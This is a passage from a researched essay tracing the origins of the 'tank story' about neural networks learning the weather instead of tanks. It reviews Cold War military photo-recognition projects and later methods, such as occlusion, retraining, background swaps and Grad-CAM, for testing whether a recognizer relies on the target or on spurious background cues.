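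The Laplacian therefore protects against only some versions of the tank story. In Minsky's version, one roll of film came out darker than the other, and the filter would have removed most of that difference. In the Dreyfus brothers' version, the network learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them, which it could still do easily after the filter. The filter also wouldn't have helped in the Rice University lecture, where the enemy tanks appeared in fuzzy spy photographs, because blurred pictures have weaker edges. Branwen cites the binary images only as a reason to doubt that the recognizer could have learned overall brightness, and he is right about that, apart from the question of the cutoff.

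The choice of photographs offers better protection. According to Branwen, the photographs in the 1964 paper look as if the camera was too low for clouds to come between it and the ground, and the light looks similar throughout, perhaps because the photographers controlled it. Branwen concludes that the team collected its photographs in a way that avoided the fault in the story. An engineer can do this with aerial film by cutting squares with and without tanks from the same frames. Both kinds then share the day, the sun, the camera and the roll of film, so a shadow edge is as likely in one as in the other. But a recognizer can still use the ground if the tank squares contain more roads or track marks than the empty ones.

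The tests that Harley, Kanal and Randall proposed in 1968 would also have exposed a recognizer that relied on weather. They calculated that if a machine recognizes 59 targets in a row, an engineer can be 95% confident that it meets the requirement to catch 95% of targets, because a machine that fell just short of the requirement would recognize 59 in a row less than one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, the machine must also process about 300 frames that contain no target without a single false alarm. They insisted that engineers run these tests only on pictures they had not used to design the machine.

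A shadow detector would pass the test on 59 tanks if all of them stood in the sun, but it would fail the test on empty frames if any were taken on a sunny day, because it would report tanks all over the frame. The network in the tank story classifies each photograph as a whole, so it can rely on the weather instead of the tank. A screening machine can't do this because it has to classify every position in the frame, and the weather is the same at all of them.

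But nobody could run that test on the computers of the time. The engineers estimated that a full evaluation by computer simulation would take many years, and they wanted money to build a prototype that could process a frame a minute.

### The Army classifies the reports

Kanal wrote in the foreword to a 1991 book on neural networks and pattern recognition that the method worked well enough on tanks for the Army agency paying for the previously unclassified project to classify its final reports. The team could not publish those results. The money it expected for an electronic machine then went to a group working on coherent optical filtering, which uses laser light to compare a photograph with a stored pattern.

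The 1968 paper's writers had lost their funding to an optical system, which helps to explain why the paper devotes many pages to the weaknesses of such systems. The optical system's time of an hour and forty minutes was their estimate. For their own design they assumed a scanner ten times as fast, reasoning that it could read the film with a moving spot of light instead of a camera tube. The Air Force, not the Army, paid for the writing of the paper.

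Kanal believed that the Army classified the reports because the recognizer worked. That may be true, but Kanal was proud of the project and gave no figures. Armies also classify reports to hide what they are looking for and how well they can see it, and if the recognizer had failed an Army test, a classified report would have hidden that too. Still, Kanal's account is the only one by a member of the team, and it mentions no failure. Kanal also did not connect the project with the tank story, although the foreword appeared in the same year that the story reached British television.

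Branwen thinks the classification let the rumor spread, because the team could not answer it by publishing further work on its system. Harley, Kanal and Randall did present the 1968 paper at a symposium, and in a footnote they answered an audience member who had pointed out that new cameras recorded far more detail than the team had assumed. The paper includes that objection but none about sunny and cloudy photographs.

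Branwen quotes from the project's 1962 report, but neither Branwen nor Liu cites the classified final reports. In 2005 the CIA released a comparable document, *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), with the contractor's name deleted. The contractor's engineers were working on the same screening problem and tested their equipment on photographs of aircraft, bridges, road intersections, tanks and various backgrounds. They complained that most of the pictures they received did not show military targets, and that the field urgently needed a standard collection with several hundred examples of each of several hundred classes. If the Philco final reports survive in an archive, a similar release could reveal how many pictures the team used, where they came from, and whether anyone outside the team tested the recognizer.

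### A question from the audience

On February 26, 2013, Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story about the tanks "comes from me". About half a century earlier, Fredkin had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Afterward he stood up and said it was obvious that the picture with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without tanks on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had "merely trained itself" to tell the brighter picture from the dimmer one.

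In his email, Fredkin does not mention the speaker's reply or any later test. Branwen argues that Fredkin knew the small 1960s field well, would probably have heard if someone had confirmed the suspicion, and would then have told Yudkowsky. That is reasonable, though Fredkin might not have heard about a secret test.

In Branwen's reconstruction, the speaker was describing the Philco recognizer, and nobody in the room could answer Fredkin's question. Someone in the audience liked the question and repeated it, and as it spread, people began to describe the possible flaw as a real one. Later tellers had to explain how the researchers discovered the mistake, so they invented a second set of photographs, a suspicious Pentagon or a failed demonstration. The story eventually reached Dreyfus, and other writers copied his printed version.

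Several details fit Fredkin's account. The Philco team worked on tanks in the right years. Fredkin's company, Information International, was in Los Angeles and did imaging work for military customers, so he had reason to attend such a talk. Harley, Kanal and Randall also list a talk by Kanal and Randall, "Target Detection in Aerial Photography", given on August 26, 1964, at WESCON, a West Coast electronics convention. That was 48 and a half years before Fredkin's email. WESCON alternated between Los Angeles and San Francisco in those years, so the place may fit as well as the date, but nobody has shown that Fredkin was there.

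A detail from Minsky's teaching also points toward Philco. Branwen reports that Tom White remembered Minsky's classes at MIT around 1997, where Minsky told a version of the tank story in which the results were "classified". The memory was twenty years old, but the detail matches something unusual about the Philco work.

Other details of Fredkin's account fit the Philco system badly. In the early 1960s a "random net" usually meant a network whose first units took their inputs from points scattered at random over the picture, as in Rosenblatt's perceptron. Philco's units examined compact neighboring patches, and the team computed the units' weights. If Liu is right that the final unit learned by trial and error, "trained" fits a little better, but "random" fits no better. Kanal and Randall thought of their method as an alternative to learning machines, so they are unlikely to have called it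 a random net. Fredkin may have used the phrase loosely after fifty years, or he may have heard a different speaker.

Fredkin's objection also fits the Philco recognizer poorly, because a filtered picture of zeros and ones retains little information about overall brightness. The speaker could still have shown the audience the original photographs, in which a difference in weather would have been obvious. Fredkin's question would then have been natural even if the Laplacian filter had already removed most of that difference from the machine's input. Branwen wonders whether the question prompted the binary images in the 1964 paper, but the team was already recommending the Laplacian in 1962, so it did not need Fredkin to point out the problem.

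In his email to Yudkowsky, Fredkin remembered two pictures of the same field, with the tanks in the sun and the empty field under cloud. The Dreyfus brothers also described pictures of the same wood with the tanks in the sun. Yudkowsky had published a version with the tanks under cloud, so Fredkin was not simply repeating it. The Dreyfus version could have come from Fredkin's question in Los Angeles. Or Fredkin could have read the story, which by 2013 had been in print for more than twenty years, and used it to fill in the details of an old memory.

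### Other candidates

The 1966 report that the CIA released describes a machine closer to Fredkin's phrase. The contractor had planned to use a recognition machine called CONFLEX I, but its memory failed, so the contractor simulated it on other computers. The simulated weights began at zero, and the program adjusted them until it classified every training picture correctly. One series of experiments set tanks against backgrounds. The report is later than Branwen's estimate of the date of the talk, but M. R. Uffelman had published a paper on CONFLEX I in 1962, and "about half a century" before 2013 could mean either year. Uffelman also wrote a paper on target detection and learning machines for the 1968 volume in which Harley, Kanal and Randall's paper first appeared. Nothing connects Fredkin with this work, but it shows that groups other than Philco could have sent a speaker to Los Angeles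 with pictures of tanks.

A user on the discussion site LessWrong suggested a much later source, a set of images of military vehicles that a team collected at the Army's Fort Carson in Colorado in November 1993. Researchers often reused the data. The user thought that either this was "almost certainly not the actual source" or people had greatly exaggerated what happened. Kaufman ruled out this source in *Detecting Tanks* because the Dreyfus brothers had published the story in 1992.

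The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski supplied another lead in *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018). According to his account of a talk by the computer vision researcher Takeo Kanade, the program Kanade wrote for a 1974 doctoral dissertation could find a tank in one image but not in others where the tank's position and the lighting were different. Liu looked up the dissertation, which is about recognizing faces, and found nothing about tanks in Kanade's list of publications. Even if Sejnowski remembered the talk correctly, Kanade's program failed because it met unfamiliar conditions, not because it had learned to recognize the weather.

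The anonymous reader who told Branwen about hearing the story in 1990 also remembered reading, during the same course, about a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to tell Russian, European and American tanks apart. The program had learned to detect trees, because the Russian tanks stood in forests and the American ones on open ground. The reader thought the source was a journal article or a textbook but could not name it, and nobody has found it. This failure is more realistic than the usual story's, since armies do photograph their own tanks and an enemy's in different places.

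That leaves the Philco project as the best candidate, and Branwen's reconstruction as plausible but unproven. Fredkin, the only person who claims to have been there when the idea first came up, remembered asking whether the recognizer had learned the weather instead of the tanks. No known document records that the Philco recognizer, or any other machine of the period, did so. A program from the Los Angeles meeting could show who spoke, and the classified reports could show how well the recognizer worked.

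## Other military photo recognizers, 1960 to the 1990s

Philco was one of several groups that tried to automate photo interpretation in the 1960s. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, where Frank Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron, started earlier, with funding from the Office of Naval Research. According to *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book about Rosenblatt and the machine, the military originally funded the perceptron partly to sort aerial reconnaissance photographs.

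### Silhouettes on the Mark I Perceptron

In *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961), Albert Murray, an engineer at the laboratory, reported tests on the Mark I Perceptron, the hardware version of Rosenblatt's design. Its input was a 20-by-20 grid of light-sensitive cells, each either on or off. Wires connected the cells, partly at random, to a layer of threshold units, and training changed only the weights on those units' outputs.

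The grid was so coarse that it turned a real aerial photograph into what Murray called an "unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". Murray therefore traced a ship, an aircraft and other objects from aerial photographs, filled in the outlines and copied the silhouettes onto slides. A second projector could add a background of hatched lines or irregular dots. On the grid, these patterns became dense blotches that represented sunlight glittering on the sea.

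Murray trained the machine to respond to the ship alone and, in a separate experiment, to an aircraft parked in a revetment, a protective bank of earth. The test pictures were always upright but could appear anywhere on the grid.

| Trained to respond to | Test picture | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Ship alone | 12 of 12 |
| Ship | Ship on lines | 10 of 12 |
| Ship | Ship on dots | 10 of 12 |
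| Ship | Lines alone | 3 of 12 |
| Ship | Dots alone | 0 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | Aircraft in revetment | 11 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | Aircraft alone | 2 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | Empty revetment | 0 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | Sheds and trenches | 0 of 12 |

Two of these checks are now called the background-only test and the target-only test. In the first, an engineer removes the target and sees whether the recognizer still reports the target. In the second, the engineer removes everything except the target. Murray ran both in 1961 without using either name.

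The machine detected the ship fairly well despite the clutter. But it also responded to 3 of 12 pictures of lines with no ship, so the lines themselves may have caused some of its ten responses to the ship on lines.

In the revetment experiment, both false alarms came from the lone aircraft and none from the empty revetment. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray had used a few examples to train the machine not to respond to empty revetments, but had not trained it on lone aircraft.

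Murray wanted to find occupied revetments, so a response to a lone aircraft counted as a mistake. Judged as an aircraft detector, the same machine found 11 of 12 aircraft inside a bank but missed 10 of 12 in the open. A threshold unit behaves this way if, for example, the aircraft adds 3 to its total, the bank adds 4, and the unit needs 5 to respond. The test on empty revetments alone would have suggested that the machine relied on the aircraft, but the test on lone aircraft showed that it needed the bank too.

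With only 12 trials, a machine that responded to 20% of all empty revetments would still have responded to none about one time in fifteen. Murray also used one slide for each scene, so each new trial changed the position on the grid but not the aircraft or the bank.

Training the machine to ignore certain shapes also made it miss more targets. In an earlier experiment, Murray trained it to respond to an X and then laid another shape or a background over the X. It detected 93% of the covered Xs. After Murray also trained it to ignore a few other shapes, it detected 65%. Murray thought more rounds of training might recover most of the loss.

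Murray's paper also mentions "tanks", but these are storage tanks, so the word can mislead anyone searching for the source of the tank story. Murray trained the machine on a regular grid of dots that represented a tank farm seen from the air. It recognized the full pattern in all 20 trials on a plain background and all 20 on a background of dots, but in only 4 of 20 on hatched lines.

The word "tanks" is also ambiguous in the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), a declassified file that includes several Cornell papers. A results table from December 1962 shows that a Cornell program recognized 59 of 60 "tanks", listed alongside ships, buildings and aircraft such as the Soviet Tu-104 airliner. Another paper in the file names storage tanks among the compact objects that the system should find, so the "tanks" in the table may have been storage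 tanks too.

### NPIC's secret interest in the Perceptron

The file comes from the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), the Washington office that interpreted film from spy planes and satellites. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2023) used declassified papers to reconstruct a secret 1963–1966 effort there to turn the Perceptron into a tool for interpreters.

NPIC had coped with the Cuban Missile Crisis through enormous amounts of overtime, and its director, Arthur Lundahl, knew that new satellites would bring back far more film. He had already asked in October 1960 for equipment that could tell man-made features from natural ones and eventually find particular shapes. In March 1963, as the Navy prepared to stop funding the Perceptron, he wrote to John Cain, who ran research and development: "Is this device (Perceptron) something we want to support?"

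Cain's staff attended briefings that month on the Perceptron and on CONFLEX I, the learning machine whose memory later failed during the 1966 screening study. Censors have removed the contractors' names from the staff's memo of April 2, but the staff evidently favored supporting the Cornell work, which they described as comprehensive and slow. By then Cornell had shifted most of its effort from recognizing images to preparing them for recognition.

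The design paper in the file explains this preparation. A program drew a square frame around each point of a photograph and calculated the average and standard deviation of the brightness along the frame. If the point's brightness differed from that average by at least two standard deviations, the program marked the point as part of an object. Like Philco's Laplacian filter, this calculation was unaffected by a constant change in brightness. Other programs then cut out each object, centered it, turned it to a standard orientation and enlarged it to a standard size, and the recognizer received only the resulting silhouette.

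The program treated anything that didn't stand out from its surroundings as background and discarded it before recognition began. Because the recognizer received only silhouettes, it could not learn the brightness of the sky, but it could still learn from shadows or trees if the program mistook them for objects. The engineers admitted that finding where an object ends looked "almost hopeless" when objects touched, ran together through their shadows or had vague outlines. In one trial, a few stray points looked like a building after the program enlarged them. The engineers expected to rule out such cases by keeping a record of the enlargement.

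They tested the recognizer itself on artificial silhouettes. It classified 444 of 450 correctly and rejected 262 of 270 other shapes. The shapes had no terrain around them, so they could not learn from this test how surroundings affected the answers. The engineers expected surroundings to help eventually. They planned to recognize an airfield from its parts and thought the type of terrain might help to classify an object.

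In June 1963 Cain set out what NPIC wanted from such machines. Interpreters spent much of their time confirming that nothing had changed at a known site, or looking through many pictures of the same place. A recognizer for this work would process photos of the same sites repeatedly, so it could rely on features of the local ground and still be useful. Changes in sunlight, season and snow would be more likely to cause problems.

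O'Connor reports no test of the Perceptron on NPIC's own film. The surviving record consists mostly of briefings, plans and Cornell papers, and ends with a January 1966 contract for a target-recognition system that excluded the Perceptron. The justification for that contract listed four other experimental systems, including one that Stanford had built for Fort Monmouth, where Philco's customer was based, and stated that all existing systems had "serious deficiencies" for operational use.

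Dobson and Mosteirin go further than O'Connor and write that Rosenblatt knew the Navy and the CIA were using the Mark I to locate military targets. The declassified papers are evidence of an evaluation, but operational use of this particular machine seems unlikely. O'Connor writes that its eye could perceive shades of gray, but Murray, who ran the experiments, wrote that it had no gray scale and could not accept ordinary photographs as input. The Mark I went to the Smithsonian in 1967.

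### Tanks against terrain, April 1966

The screening study that the CIA released with its contractor's name deleted used photographs of tanks and reported figures. Its equipment swept a narrow slit across each photograph at many angles and recorded the total light that came through. Moving or turning an object changes when its signal arrives but not the signal's shape. Ten electronic filters ignored the timing, so they could produce nearly the same measurements wherever the object lay.

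A slit, however, lets through light from everything along its length, so each measurement mixed the target with the ground around it. The engineers chose pictures in which the target took up about a tenth of the frame. Cornell's programs, by contrast, tried to remove the background.

The engineers trained a simulated learning machine on tanks and on backgrounds of natural terrain and other man-made objects. On pictures not used in training, it correctly classified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds. They reported a weighted overall score of 84.3%.

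These three figures are consistent only if about 83% of the test pictures showed tanks. A machine that always answered "tank" would therefore have scored about 83%, almost as high as the reported result. If tanks and backgrounds are weighted equally, the machine's accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had learned something. But it raised a false alarm on nearly four backgrounds in ten, far more than the Philco engineers would have accepted.

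A second version of the equipment did no better on a broader mix of targets, including roads and buildings. It classified 76.9% of targets and 63.2% of backgrounds correctly, though many of the tests used shifted or turned copies of the training pictures. The engineers thought missed targets usually mattered more than false alarms. They gave the example of the missiles in Cuba, where a false alarm would have been embarrassing but a miss could have been disastrous.

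The engineers did not establish what the machine had used to recognize tanks. The project's background slides included bare ground, woodland, snow and shorelines, but the engineers did not describe the ground around the tanks. If few of the tanks stood in snow, for example, snow would have been a reliable sign of "background". Some of the target slides also contained opaque edges and "auxiliary information". If such markings were more common in one class than in the other, they could have been a shortcut like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The engineers did not report checking for this.

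They did say they had left the question open. They listed context, which they defined as the surrounding imagery, among the factors that "will all have to be verified". They aimed to show that accuracy did not depend on an object's position or orientation, and had some success. In one test on tank pictures at four orientations, the machine recognized 178 of 206. They said the pictures came from the Air Force and the Army but did not identify the sites, so it is impossible to tell whether the test included a new site.

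In an appendix reviewing the field, they suggested that each company chose its test photographs according to the peculiarities of its own device, "since good results promote any program". They proposed a shared library of film showing every class of target in different environments and seasons, at different scales and on film of varying quality. Such a library could have exposed a machine that relied on the weather, if each class appeared under the same range of conditions.

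At least one target-recognition device was deliberately used to measure weather. In *Density Discrimination for Printer Utilization Study*, Manevitz, Edie and Sebestyen tested whether the Semi-Automatic Target Recognition Device could measure cloud cover on Air Force reconnaissance film. On 70% of the frames it measured the percentage of cloud to an accuracy of 15%. On the others it often mistook water or distant, hazy ground for cloud. Weather is an easy cue in the tank story because the photographer takes the same wood twice. On film of varied places, brightness is a less reliable sign of the weather, partly because water can look like cloud.

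### One tank in front of one grove

By 1970 researchers could store a photograph in a computer as more than a million numbers, each recording one of 64 levels of gray. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Proceedings of the 1970 Army Numerical Analysis Conference* (1971) include a study of tank photographs by James Rapp, of the Army's Aberdeen center in Maryland, and two Air Force colleagues. Rapp wanted to know which measurements of a small patch of a photograph could distinguish a tank from its background.

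Rapp had 11 photographs of one medium tank standing just in front of a thick grove of trees. Between pictures, the crew turned the tank 30 degrees in place. Rapp cut out 70 square patches that lay almost entirely on the tank, showing its turret, wheels, or front and rear. Rapp also cut out 64 background patches of trees and foreground, all from a single picture because the ground was the same in every photograph.

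For each patch, Rapp calculated 27 features from its geometrical moments, which describe how brightness is spread around the patch's center. The calculation first divides each brightness value by the patch's total, which Rapp noted removed the effects of scene brightness and exposure time. For example, if a patch has four elements with values of 10, 10, 20 and 40, their shares are 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, and doubling the light does not change them. The Philco team's Laplacian filter did not remove the effect of such a doubling.

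Rapp then found the cutoff on each feature that best separated the two classes and averaged the fractions of tank and background patches that fell on the correct side. A useless feature would score about 0.5. The weakest scored 0.58 and the best 0.84, after a filter had sharpened the detail in the patches. A different comparison of wheels against trees reached 0.96.

Each patch showed either tank or background, so the recognizer had no context to exploit. But Rapp compared only one tank with one grove. He also chose each cutoff on the same patches used to score it, so there was no held-out test, either at this site or at a new one. A feature that separated wheels from these trees might have failed on bare branches or a stone wall. Rapp warned that the patch size and placement were arbitrary and that there were few samples, but did not list the single site as a limitation.

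At the same conference, Martin Levine of McGill University surveyed methods for choosing features. He said engineers had "no theory to guide us" about which ones mattered and had relied on trial and error. The program also listed a talk on scene analysis by Marvin Minsky, who later told the tank story. Rapp's study does not resemble the story, since every photograph showed both the tank and the trees, but Minsky clearly had opportunities to hear about Army work on tank pictures.

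### Infrared images and the return of neural networks

Infrared cameras let engineers assume that a target would be hotter than its background. In *Object Detection in Infrared Images*, Milgram and Rosenfeld summarized a two-year project of the late 1970s on finding tanks and trucks, funded by DARPA and the Army's Night Vision Laboratory. They treated a target as a uniformly hot region against a uniformly cooler background.

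Their program used this assumption to choose a cutoff temperature. Away from edges, the points of such an image fall into two groups, cool ground and hot vehicle, and a suitable cutoff lies between them. At the edges, the typical value lies halfway between target and ground, so it can serve as the cutoff. The program marked everything hotter than the cutoff as a possible target, then checked whether each marked region's border coincided with a sharp edge.

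Infrared imaging replaces the problem of visible shadows with other problems. Milgram and Rosenfeld listed sun angle, wind, smoke and surface materials among the factors that complicate infrared readings at long range. A rule based on finding hot regions would also have difficulty detecting a vehicle that had cooled to ground temperature.

They were careful about one artificial kind of background. To save computing time, they worked on small windows cut around the targets. Statistics of a whole window, such as its range of brightness, predicted well whether it held an object, but this depended on the window's size. A camera in the field does not supply a window already cut to fit a tank, so they avoided methods that assumed one target in the middle of each picture. They also recognized that windows with targets could not give a reliable false-alarm rate, so they ran their programs on small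 windows with no target and on large ones that were mostly clutter, which amounts to a background-only test.

Because of classification, they could not learn much about the sensor or the conditions in which the Army had taken the images, which limited what else they could check. Without a record of place, time and weather, researchers cannot deliberately hold back one site or day for testing, and they may not notice that all the tank images came from the same site or day.

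Neural networks had meanwhile fallen out of favor. They returned after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training several layers of units together. Rosenblatt had described a procedure of that name in 1962 but, according to Dobson and Mosteirin, could not fully implement it.

Earlier recognizers could learn shortcuts, but their designs limited the cues available. Murray's machine had fixed wiring between its eye and its first units, Cornell's later design used only silhouettes, and Rapp calculated 27 features chosen in advance. A network trained by backpropagation learns its first layer as well, so it can build detectors for whatever separates the classes in its training pictures, including tree trunks or the texture of a particular field.

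How much that matters depends on the pictures, which were scarce for a long time. According to O'Connor, there wasn't enough imagery to train such networks properly until the first decade of the 2000s. The Fort Carson images, which a LessWrong user once suggested as the source of the tank story, were taken at one Army post in one month, so a random split would have put the same ground and season in both the training and test sets. Engineers asked for a shared image library in 1966, but the closest thing to one came only in the mid-1990s, when MSTAR provided a collection of radar images of military vehicles.

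## Testing whether a recognizer looks at the target

Murray could check the 1961 ship detector by changing slides, because the ship and the clutter were on separate projectors. A photograph contains both the target and the background, so an engineer has to separate them first, which can itself change the recognizer's output.

### Covering parts of a photograph

The simplest test is to cover part of an image and see whether the recognizer's answer changes. In *Picasso* (2017), Henderson and Rothe described a free program for doing this, which their company, Merantix, had released that May. They asked whether it could have helped the researchers in the tank story.

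To make an occlusion map, a program moves a blank patch across the image and records the probability that the recognizer gives to "tank" at each position. The map is dark wherever covering the image lowered that probability. Henderson and Rothe tried this on VGG16, a standard network for everyday photographs, with one picture of US Army crews in Renault tanks. The network still classified the picture as a tank when the patch covered sky, but became much less certain when it covered the treads. A saliency map of the same picture was brightest on the tank.

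This is good evidence that VGG16 used the tank in that picture. But Henderson and Rothe did not try the program on a network with the fault in the story, one trained on tanks under cloud and empty woods in sun. The sky result alone would not have revealed that fault. Suppose a recognizer measures only average brightness, sunny pictures average 40 units brighter than cloudy ones, and the patch covers 1/25 of the image. Replacing sky at 200 with gray at 120 lowers the average by only 3.2 units, so the answer would probably stay the same. The tread result is more useful because VGG16 lost a lot of confidence there, and a brightness recognizer would not have.

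An occlusion map works best for a cue in one place. It can miss a cue spread over the whole image, like the weather, or one that appears twice, because the recognizer can still use the uncovered copy.

### Altering the image or retraining the network

Recognizers are usually not trained on images with blank patches. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average color, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way scored 63.5%. Most of the information was still in the remaining pixels, so the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

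Altering the input of a finished recognizer tests that recognizer, but on images unlike any it was trained on. Retraining on the altered images avoids this problem, but it tests a different network. It measures what information a region contains, which the original recognizer may never have used.

The sunny-day collection, in which 90% of the tank photographs and 10% of the empty ones are sunny, shows the difference. One recognizer labels a photograph "tank" whenever the sun is out. Another relies on the tank's outline, misses 30% of the tanks because of camouflage, and never raises a false alarm. Assume an engineer can paint tanks out or paste them in without leaving a trace.

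| Test | Weather recognizer | Outline recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 90% right | 85% right |
| Tank painted out of the tank photographs | Still answers "tank" for 90% | Answers "tank" for none |
| Tank pasted into cloudy scenes | Finds none | Finds 70% |
| New network trained and tested with every tank painted out | About 90% right | About 90% right |

The last row is the same for both recognizers because it involves neither. It shows that the collection has a confound, which is a reason to distrust any recognizer trained on the collection, but the outline recognizer does not rely on the confound.

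If a new network trained on the background alone does no better than chance, the background probably offers no shortcut by itself. It might still help in combination with the target, for example if the contrast between vehicle and ground differs between classes. A classifier can also do badly without the background even when the target alone is enough for a high score. In Shaya's summary of earlier radar work, removing the clutter cut an already trained classifier's score from 98% to 33%, although a network given only the target had reached 97.2%.

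Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that they were evaluating a different network from the one they wanted to explain, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also points this out. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks from scratch for each condition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still rates retraining as one of the more defensible checks, because it controls for how strange the altered images are.

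Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, trained networks on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. These networks changed their answers much less when someone later covered parts of an image. An engineer who plans to run such tests can train the recognizer this way from the start and then test the same network that will go into service.

### Why a blank fill is a strange input

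Jain and colleagues also found that as they blacked out small squares of an image, a standard convolutional network increasingly answered with a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". An image with black squares all over it looks somewhat like a crossword. By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, most of the answers had little to do with its contents, even when they covered the least important parts first.

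A tank recognizer that fails when someone blacks out the ground may be reacting to the black itself. One control is to repeat the test with several fills. If the answers differ, the fill is affecting the result. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, places each cut-out object on plain black, plain white and a random pattern called 1/f noise, in which broad patches of light and dark are stronger than fine detail, as in natural scenes.

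Another control is to avoid filling the hole. A vision transformer is a network that cuts the image into small squares and processes them as a set, so an engineer can leave some squares out. A convolutional network cannot skip a region because it slides its detectors over the whole image. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually kept its original answer even with large parts of the image missing, and that its mistakes were closer to the right class than a convolutional network's.

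### Background-only and target-only tests

A background-only test removes the target from each image, and a target-only test removes everything else. Either test can use a finished recognizer or a new network trained on the masked images. Researchers who want to know whether a dataset contains a shortcut mostly train a new network, but that network can learn to identify targets from the shape of the mask.

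Suppose a collection has equal numbers of photos of two trucks, one 6 meters long and one 9 meters long, in identical fields. An engineer covers each truck with a tightly fitting black box and trains a network on the resulting images. The network can score 100% by using the size of the box, even though the fields contain no clue.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyzed this leak with information theory, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Write *C* for the class, *M* for the mask and *x′* for the image after masking and filling. Then

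*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*x′*; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*)

The left side is what a new network can learn about the class from the masked images. The right side combines the information in the visible pixels, the information in the mask, and a correction for what the mask would still reveal to someone who had seen the filled image. Telling two equally common trucks apart takes one bit. In the example, the fields supply 0 bits and the mask supplies 1. The correction is 0 because the outline of the black box is visible in the filled image. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for a perfect score.

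The formula suggests that, to fix this, an engineer can either make the mask uninformative, so that *I*(*C*; *M*) is zero, or hide it with a fill that blends into its surroundings. Rong and colleagues hid the mask by filling each hole with noisy values interpolated from the pixels around it. They found that they could then skip the retraining without much change in the results, saving up to 99% of the computation.

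Shaya took the first route and used a square of the same size for every vehicle in a collection, which hides the vehicle's length. The square's position could still help to identify the vehicle, for example if the operator tended to put buses near the edge of the image. Shaya therefore trained another network, the mask-position control, on only the map of hidden and visible pixels. On the 40-class ATRNet-STAR collection, it scored 5.2%, against 2.5% for guessing and 63.3% for the background itself, so position explained very little of the background's score.

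Removing the target does not always remove its traces:

- Engineers often stretch the contrast of an image so that its darkest and brightest pixels cover the full range. If they do this before removing a very bright vehicle, the ground will be darker than it would otherwise be, and a network can learn that. Shaya calculated the stretch from the visible pixels only.
- A shadow that extends beyond the square carries the target's outline into the "background". Repeating the test with larger squares exposes this, since the score should then fall.
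- *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) includes one background-only set in which a black shape follows the object's outline. A network could recognize the object from its silhouette. Another of its sets avoids this by covering the object's whole bounding box with tiles of the surrounding background.

Target-only tests with a fixed square have the reverse problem, because the square also contains ground. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya kept a square of 80 by 80 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle is 45 by 45. In a typical "target-only" image, then, more than two thirds of the visible pixels lie outside the vehicle's box, so a high score does not prove that the vehicle alone is enough. Cutting along the vehicle's outline would avoid this problem, but it requires an accurate outline for every image.

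### Swapping backgrounds

In a background swap, the engineer cuts out the target, pastes it onto another background, and records whether the recognizer's answer matches the target, the new background or neither. This keeps every part of the image filled with something plausible.

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves marks, such as a hard edge or light from the wrong direction. To control for this, Xiao and colleagues made two test sets from photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. In one set they pasted each object onto the background of another photograph of the same class, and in the other onto a background from a randomly chosen class. Both sets contain these marks, so the difference between the scores measures how much the network depends on a background of the right class.

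For one standard network, accuracy was 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones. The controlled estimate of the background's effect is the 6-point difference between the two sets of swapped backgrounds. Comparing the random swaps with the originals would have given about 20 points, but the other 14 come from the pasting or from a poorer fit between the object and its new scene. Xiao and colleagues also took the new backgrounds from pictures whose object they had covered with tiles, so that a pasted dog, for example, would not have another dog behind it.

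An engineer who suspects a particular cue can also add it to images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, took images that a network did not assign to a certain class, added a cue such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and counted how many the network then assigned to that class. They treated a network as dependent on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue. For a network trained on tanks under cloud and empty woods in sun, the equivalent would be replacing a sunny sky with a cloudy one in pictures of empty woods. This tests a finished recognizer directly, but only for cues that someone has thought of.

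### Saliency maps

Saliency maps seem to avoid that limit because they show whatever the recognizer used. The simplest kind, which Picasso also draws, shows for each pixel how much the score for a class would change if that pixel were slightly brighter.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with a late layer of a convolutional network instead of the pixels. This layer consists of many small grids called feature maps, and each one records where in the image some pattern appears. The method has three steps:

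1. Choose a class, such as "tank", and calculate how much its score *y* would change with a small increase in each cell of each feature map *A*ₖ.
2. Average these values over all *Z* cells of a map to get one weight for it: *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero: *L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

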